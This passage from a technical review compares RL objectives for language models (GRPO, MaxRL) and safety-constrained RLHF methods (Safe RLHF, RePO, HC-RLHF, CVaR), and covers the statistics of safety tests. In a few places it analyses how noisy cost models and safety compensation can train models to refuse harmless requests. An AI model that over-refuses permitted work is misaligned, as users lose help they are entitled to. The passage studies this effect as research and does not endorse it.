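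To reduce noise, the practical version also subtracts the mean reward, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by that mean. It skips groups with no successes, which lowers $N$ by one in the formula. In a group of eight, the methods give these advantages:

| Method | One correct: correct response | One correct: each wrong response | Seven correct: each correct response | Seven correct: wrong response |
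|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| MaxRL | +7 | −1 | +0.14 | −1 |

MaxRL makes much more of a rare success than GRPO does, and less of a rare failure.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train on the exact log-probability. Plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely matched exact training. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze beat GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school maths problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data.

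They then trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL's single-sample accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. The difference was larger in pass@$k$ for high $k$, where MaxRL beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. Given a checker that can pick out the correct answers, MaxRL's models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also tried dividing by the mean and found no consistent gain over GRPO, but its runs lasted only 80 steps, which may be too short for a method that starts slowly.

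GRPO's weight rises again on easy prompts, and Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to its loss of variety. In safety training, where a "correct" response is a harmless one, developers may want more weight on nearly solved prompts. They could modify MaxRL to divide by the number of failures instead of successes. By symmetry, the weight would then be $(1-p^N)/(1-p)$, which is about 8 at a pass rate of 0.999 with eight samples and approaches 1,000 as the number of samples grows. Davis and Recht mention dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which emphasizes both very easy and very hard prompts. This makes $h$ roughly the log-odds of success and gives a weight of about 1,000 at a pass rate of 0.999, given enough samples.

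### Does the curve matter?

Davis and Recht doubt that any of these curves is better than plain $h(p) = p$. With a single prompt, maximising any increasing function of the pass rate is the same as maximising the pass rate. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, the best policy answers every prompt correctly every time, whatever the curve. They compare choosing a curve to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which find equally good solutions when the classes are cleanly separable. However, they accept that the curve may affect how training gets to the solution.

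But training usually stops before the model has solved every prompt, and the curve determines which prompts improve first. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so a perfect score was possible on all of them. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may come from step size, since at the same learning rate GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's on every prompt.

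Prompts also compete for the model's capacity, and then even the best possible policy depends on the curve. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, gives an example. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. The usual method gives the right answer, A, on 70% of them, but the other 30% have a subtle condition that makes the right answer B. The model has to give A with the same probability $q$ on all of them. Plain reinforcement learning maximises

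$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model then always answers A and is right 70% of the time. GRPO's arcsine objective leads to the same policy. The average logarithm, $0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q = 0.7$. The model is then right only 58% of the time, but 16 samples almost always include the correct answer to either kind of problem.

The prompts play the same role here as the raters in earlier sections. Under a linear average, the model always gives the answer that suits 70% of the prompts, while the logarithm gives B, the minority answer, a share equal to its frequency. With the logarithm, the model still produces some B answers, which training can reward if the model later learns to recognise the subtle condition. Under the linear objective, it would have stopped producing them.

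Fan connects this to scoring rules, which measure how good a probability forecast is. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithm is such a rule, and so is the Brier score, $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$, where $q(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $a^*$ is the correct answer. Rearranging this definition gives

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac12\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2$$

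The left side is the pass rate. The last term is half the probability that two samples give the same answer, whether or not it is correct, so maximising the pass rate includes a reward for repeating the most common answer.

Fan also proves that MaxRL loses part of the logarithm's advantage when groups are small. For five answers that are correct on 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the problems, the best policy under MaxRL with groups of eight gives almost no probability to the last three. With groups of 64, its probabilities roughly match those percentages.

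Fan's own method lowers each response's reward by the share of the group's other responses that gave the same answer. If half of the samples give the same wrong answer, each gets a reward of about −0.5, while a wrong answer given by 5% of the samples gets about −0.05. This produces a training signal even when every response is wrong. During roughly the last fifth of training, Fan gradually removes the subtraction to regain single-sample accuracy.

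The evidence on real models is limited. After 150 steps of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-sample accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, while pass@16 stayed at 83.6%. The share of problems on which the correct answer appeared but wasn't the most common one rose from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change of six problems. Fan tested the new method only in simulations. In the most favourable one, it raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 95.8% but lowered single-sample accuracy at full randomness from 76.9% to 75.4%. That simulation assumes the model learns to tell problems apart ten times more slowly than it learns a general preference for common answers, and Fan says only training large models can show whether this is realistic.

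### Which prompts, and how many of each

The average over prompts also depends on how often each prompt appears. If $f(x)$ is the share of training prompts equal to $x$, a gain in the pass rate $p(x)$ has weight $f(x)\,h'(p(x))$. Doubling a prompt's frequency therefore doubles this weight, as would doubling the slope of $h$ at $p(x)$. Near-duplicate prompts act as extra copies, just as near-duplicate responses do in a Borda score.

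Suppose 1% of prompts are medical questions with a pass rate of 0.01, and the rest are ordinary questions with a pass rate of 0.9. The medical questions then have these shares of the total weight:

| Method | Unlimited samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 1% | 1% |
| Rejection sampling | 48% | 6.6% |
| GRPO | 3% | 1.1% |

With eight samples, none of the three methods makes up for the small number of medical prompts. Developers who want medical prompts to have more weight can sample them more often with any algorithm. But this helps little if the model almost never answers them correctly, because most of the extra groups will contain only failures.

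The mix of prompts can matter less than expected. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model on four sets of questions, from 57,000 varied problems down to 2,000 basic ones. With a prompt format that suited the model poorly, the narrow sets led to lower final accuracy. With a format that suited it better, the best result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. They conclude that training mostly reinforced reasoning the model could already do. They tested only maths, so we can infer little about whether practice on one kind of request carries over to a very different kind, such as medical advice.

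Instead of choosing weights in advance, developers can train for the worst-off type of prompt, as MaxMin-RLHF does for groups of people:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in g}\big[p(x)\big]$$

where $g$ is a type of prompt. If the average pass rates are 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for general questions and 0.3 for medicine, all the weight goes to medicine until it catches up with general questions. A softer version gives each type a weight proportional to $\exp(-\eta\,\bar p_g)$, where $\bar p_g$ is its average pass rate. With $\eta = 5$, medicine gets 88% of the weight, general questions 7% and coding 4%. Setting $\eta$ to zero weights the types equally.

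A type that the model can't learn is a problem for this objective. If a third of the medical questions have wrong reference answers, their average pass rate may never rise above about 0.67, and training will keep concentrating on them instead of improving other types. Comparing each type's pass rate with the best that a model trained only on that type can reach would avoid this, but this requires an extra training run for each type.

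Like MaxMin-RLHF, worst-type training averages before it takes the minimum, so it can miss a failure that a curve applied to each prompt would pick up. Suppose a type has ten prompts, nine with a pass rate of 1 and one with a pass rate of 0.01. Its average is 0.90, so it doesn't affect the objective as long as another type averages 0.8. Taking the logarithm of each prompt's pass rate would give the failing prompt 100 times the weight of each of the others. Splitting the type more finely would also expose the failure, but having more types makes the minimum more sensitive to chance, as it does with groups of people.

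## Safety limits that hold on average and rare failures

When developers add a safety score to the reward, enough helpfulness can still make up for harm. They can instead set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. The usual version is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. With $c(x,y)$ for the cost of a response, the objective is

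$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le 0$$

A positive cost means the cost model rates the response as unsafe. Comparisons between responses can't determine where zero lies, so the cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises $r-\lambda c$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the mean cost is above zero and lowering it while the mean is below zero.

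### How safe responses pay for unsafe ones

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, and 995 answers have a cost of −1 while five have a cost of +20. The mean is (−995 + 100)/1,000 = −0.895, so the model meets a limit of zero. If we apply $\max(c,0)$ to each cost before averaging, the mean is 0.1, which exceeds the limit. The worst 1% consists of ten answers, five at +20 and five at −1, and their mean is 9.5.

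The limit on the mean would allow up to 47 answers with a cost of +20. If the model became more cautious on the other prompts and their cost fell to −2, it would allow 90. Because $r-\lambda c$ is linear in the cost, lowering the cost from −1 to −2 on a harmless prompt raises it as much as lowering the cost from 20 to 19 on a dangerous one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". It can make a model too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

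Maximising helpfulness also tends to use up any slack in the limit. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a constrained form of DPO. The most helpful version that met the limit had a mean cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. If its costs were normally distributed, nearly half of its responses would be unsafe. A more cautious version had a mean of −9.47 and a standard deviation of 12.41, which on the same assumption would make about 22% unsafe. Its average reward was 2.90 instead of 4.26, so the first version is the better solution under this objective.

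### Three places for the rectifier

The function $\max(c,0)$, known as a rectifier, is convex. Jensen's inequality therefore puts its three possible positions in order:

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[c],\,0\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max\big(\mathbb{E}_y[c],\,0\big)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max(c,0)\big]$$

For example, take two prompts with two responses each. The first prompt's responses cost −9 and +3, and the second's cost −2 and +4.

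| Position of the rectifier | Value in the example | What a value of zero would guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| After all averaging | 0 | The overall mean is at most zero |
| After averaging each prompt's responses | 0.5 | Every prompt's mean is at most zero |
| On every response | 1.75 | The policy never writes an unsafe response |

In the example with 1,000 prompts, each prompt has only one answer, so the last two positions both give 0.1.

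Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the rectifier after all averaging. Their objective is $\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$, where $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that stays fixed during training. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, breaking the limit can raise the average reward by at most $R$, so the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $R/\lambda$. The penalty disappears once the mean is below the limit, even if some responses are dangerous. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't enforce safety for each sample, but argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst violation.

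Their cost model also reduces how much safe responses can compensate for unsafe ones. It is a classifier that gives each response a number between 0 and 1, so a nonlinear step does come before the averaging. With a limit of 0.05 on the average, one response at 1 needs at least 19 others to offset it, even if they all get 0, the lowest possible score. The limit then works roughly as a cap on the share of unsafe responses, regardless of how bad each one is.

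### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues put the rectifier on every response. Their method, RePO, replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max(c(x,y),0)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the policy has any chance of writing an unsafe response, the expected rectified cost is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the objective arbitrarily low. Only policies that are always safe avoid this, so the problem is equivalent to limiting the cost of every response. No ordinary language model strictly meets this limit, because it gives every possible text some probability.

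The practical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts and compute their rewards and costs.
2. Split the batch into safe and unsafe responses.
3. Train on reward alone for the safe responses, and on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$, for the unsafe ones.
4. Raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a maximum.

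In Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ falls when the mean cost is low enough, but in RePO it never falls. RePO's maximum $\lambda$ was 15 in one experiment and 80 in another, so in practice an unsafe response that is helpful enough can still improve the objective. A safe response gets no extra reward for becoming even safer, which removes one reason to refuse harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The same cost model supplied both the training signal and the first two safety measures in the table. GPT-4o judged safety, mostly on prompts from other datasets.

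| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
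| Llama, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met the limit on average by a wide margin, but 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO cut that share to 8.5%, which is still far from guaranteeing that every response is safe.

The comparison with Safe RLHF does not test the rectifier alone, though Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that others had released, and for Llama, they trained RePO with two and a half times the learning rate of Safe RLHF. RePO also reached a lower mean cost on both models, so part of its advantage may come from stronger training against harm in general.

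Their training curves give more direct evidence. They trained Alpaca with each method five times on sets of prompts that differed in how safe its initial responses were. On one set, nearly half of the responses were unsafe but the mean cost was already below zero, and Safe RLHF did not improve safety further. Near the end of training, about a third of the samples in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with a few with RePO.

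### High confidence about the mean

Developers estimate the mean cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guards against this. It trains under a deliberately pessimistic limit, the estimated mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and then tests the model on $m$ prompts held back from training. The model passes if

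$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;\text{limit}$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean cost in the test, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the method returns no model. With $t$ set for 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true mean exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

The guarantee covers only the mean. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 1.48 and the upper bound on the mean is −0.835, so the model easily meets a limit of zero. More test data would only increase confidence that the mean is about −0.895.

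The test also assumes that sample means follow a normal distribution, which may not hold when large costs are rare. Suppose 1% of responses have a cost of +20 and the rest have a cost of −0.1. The true mean is +0.101, which breaks the limit, but a sample of 100 responses contains no failures 37% of the time, and the model then passes. A test of 1,000 responses would almost always reject it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also offer a bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires a known range of costs. Both versions assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

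Another weakness is that the HC-RLHF cost model learns only from comparisons, without labels marking responses as safe or unsafe. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a mean cost below zero has no fixed relation to the share of harmful responses.

Even so, the pessimistic limit seems to help in practice. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated a small Llama model trained with HC-RLHF as less harmful than its Safe RLHF counterpart in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%. Penalising the standard deviation narrows the spread of costs, which may have reduced the worst ones. But unusually safe responses also widen the spread, so the penalty is an indirect way to discourage harm.

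### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning in general, the limit applies to this average instead of the overall mean. With $\alpha = 1$ the two are the same, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome. It can also be written with a rectifier whose threshold $\eta$ moves:

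$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

In the example with 1,000 prompts and $\alpha = 0.01$, the best threshold is −1, and the formula gives −1 + 100 × 0.005 × 21 = 9.5. Whether the model passes a limit of zero depends on $\alpha$. It fails at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the mean of the worst 10% is +0.05, but passes at $\alpha = 0.2$, where the mean of the worst 20% is −0.475.

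RePO's threshold stays at zero, so a response counts only if the cost model rates it unsafe, while CVaR always covers the worst share of responses, even when all of them are safe. Both deal with variation across responses, whereas the low quantiles in distributional preference learning reflect uncertainty about the score of a single response.

The order of aggregation matters here too. Developers can average the worst share of responses within each prompt and then average over prompts, or they can pool all the responses before taking the worst share. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works within each prompt first. If the five bad prompts in the example always produce a cost of +20 and the others always produce −1, the worst 1% of each prompt's responses have the same cost as the rest. Averaging over prompts then gives −0.895, the same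 as the ordinary mean, while pooling gives 9.5. If every prompt instead has a 0.5% chance of a +20 response, both orders give 9.5. Computing CVaR within prompts therefore gives extra weight to rare bad responses, but not to prompts on which the model always fails. The pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the per-prompt values.

Liu, Wu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it should be. They compared it with models trained for a single $\alpha$, mainly using a tiny language model with 70 million parameters. Higher scores in the table are better:

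| Training target | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% improved both measures. On positive film reviews, it seems to have reduced ordinary performance somewhat, though the review scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The worst 10% is still a broad target compared with failures that occur once in 200 responses.

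Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool the costs and compare the whole distribution with that of the reference policy. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q(0.99)$ is higher than 99% of the costs. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where $w$ says how much each quantile counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The rectifier here counts improvements and leaves out deteriorations. Suppose every reference response costs 0, and the new policy's responses cost −20 in 60% of cases and +5 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 12, which meets the researchers' requirement of 10 although 40% of responses got worse. They acknowledge that the requirement guarantees an improvement only if no quantile gets worse. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles,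 as CVaR does, prevents gains elsewhere from satisfying it.

Their results fit this analysis. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times per method. The cost model rated 93% of responses safe with Safe RLHF, 92% with equally weighted RAD and 97% with CVaR weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the tail but a higher mean cost, and it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with the rest tied, but the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs.

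These papers all use Safe RLHF or a similar method as a baseline. But their base models, prompts and cost models differ, so their percentages can't show whether RePO, HC-RLHF or RAD is safest.

### Few failures and many false alarms

Objectives that target rare failures have little data to learn from. If 0.5% of responses are unsafe, 53% of batches of 128 contain no unsafe response, and RePO's rectified cost is zero in those batches. With a batch of that size, CVaR estimates the mean of the worst 1% from one or two responses and weights each by 100, so a different sample can give a very different update.

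The problem is worse within a single prompt, since the worst 1% of 16 responses is less than one response. Liu, Wu and colleagues train a small network to predict the threshold $\eta$ from the prompt and $\alpha$, so the estimate for one prompt can use data from others. They prove that the error in the estimated update shrinks with more prompts and more responses per prompt. Methods that weight prompts by pass rate, discussed in the last section, also depend on finding failures.

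Errors in the cost model matter more for a limit on the tail than for a limit on the mean. Suppose 0.5% of responses are unsafe and the model flags all of them, but it also flags 2% of the safe ones. About 80% of the flagged responses are then false alarms. Negative costs on other responses can offset these errors under a limit on the mean, but a rectifier on every response prevents this. The policy then mostly learns to avoid harmless content, which it can easily do by refusing.

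Pandit and colleagues found many such errors. On 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, while human reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe. It flagged one refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of the alarming words. The count of 94 is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, who used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project that rated over 90% of such responses as safe. Different prompts or cut-offs may explain much of the gap.

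Pandit and colleagues blame the training data as well as the words. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels for safe or unsafe. When raters compare two safe responses, the loss pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one, sometimes past zero. They therefore train their own cost model on the labels alone. It also makes mistakes in the other direction. Reviewers considered 56 of the 898 responses it rated safe (6.2%) to be unsafe. Moving the rectifier can't help with these, because their costs are already below the limit.

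### What a test without failures can rule out

Safety tests average over prompts and responses just as training does, and they can miss the same failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million responses at that rate |
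|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times and never got a model whose mean cost exceeded the limit. By this formula, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the trials barely support the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

The samples also have to be independent. Suppose the model always fails on 0.5% of prompts and never on the others. A test with 100 responses to each of ten random prompts has 1,000 samples, but 95% of the time the test includes none of the failing prompts. One response to each of 1,000 random prompts would reveal a failure 99% of the time. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to about $6/n$. These bounds don't apply when people search for prompts that break the model, since those prompts aren't a random sample.

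A high average can also hide a category in which the model usually fails. Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF model on 120 jailbreak prompts, and it gave unsafe responses to 98 of them (82%), as rated by their cost model. Their own model gave unsafe responses to 14. If jailbreaks made up 1% of a test and the Safe RLHF model failed on 0.1% of the other prompts, it would still respond safely to 99.1% of all prompts.

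Reporting each category separately would reveal this, but it leaves fewer samples for each. With 1,000 prompts spread evenly over 20 categories, a category with no observed failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%. For 95% confidence in all 20 categories at once, the bound rises to 11.3%. Lowering each category's individual bound to 0.3% would take about 1,000 prompts per category, or 20,000 in total.
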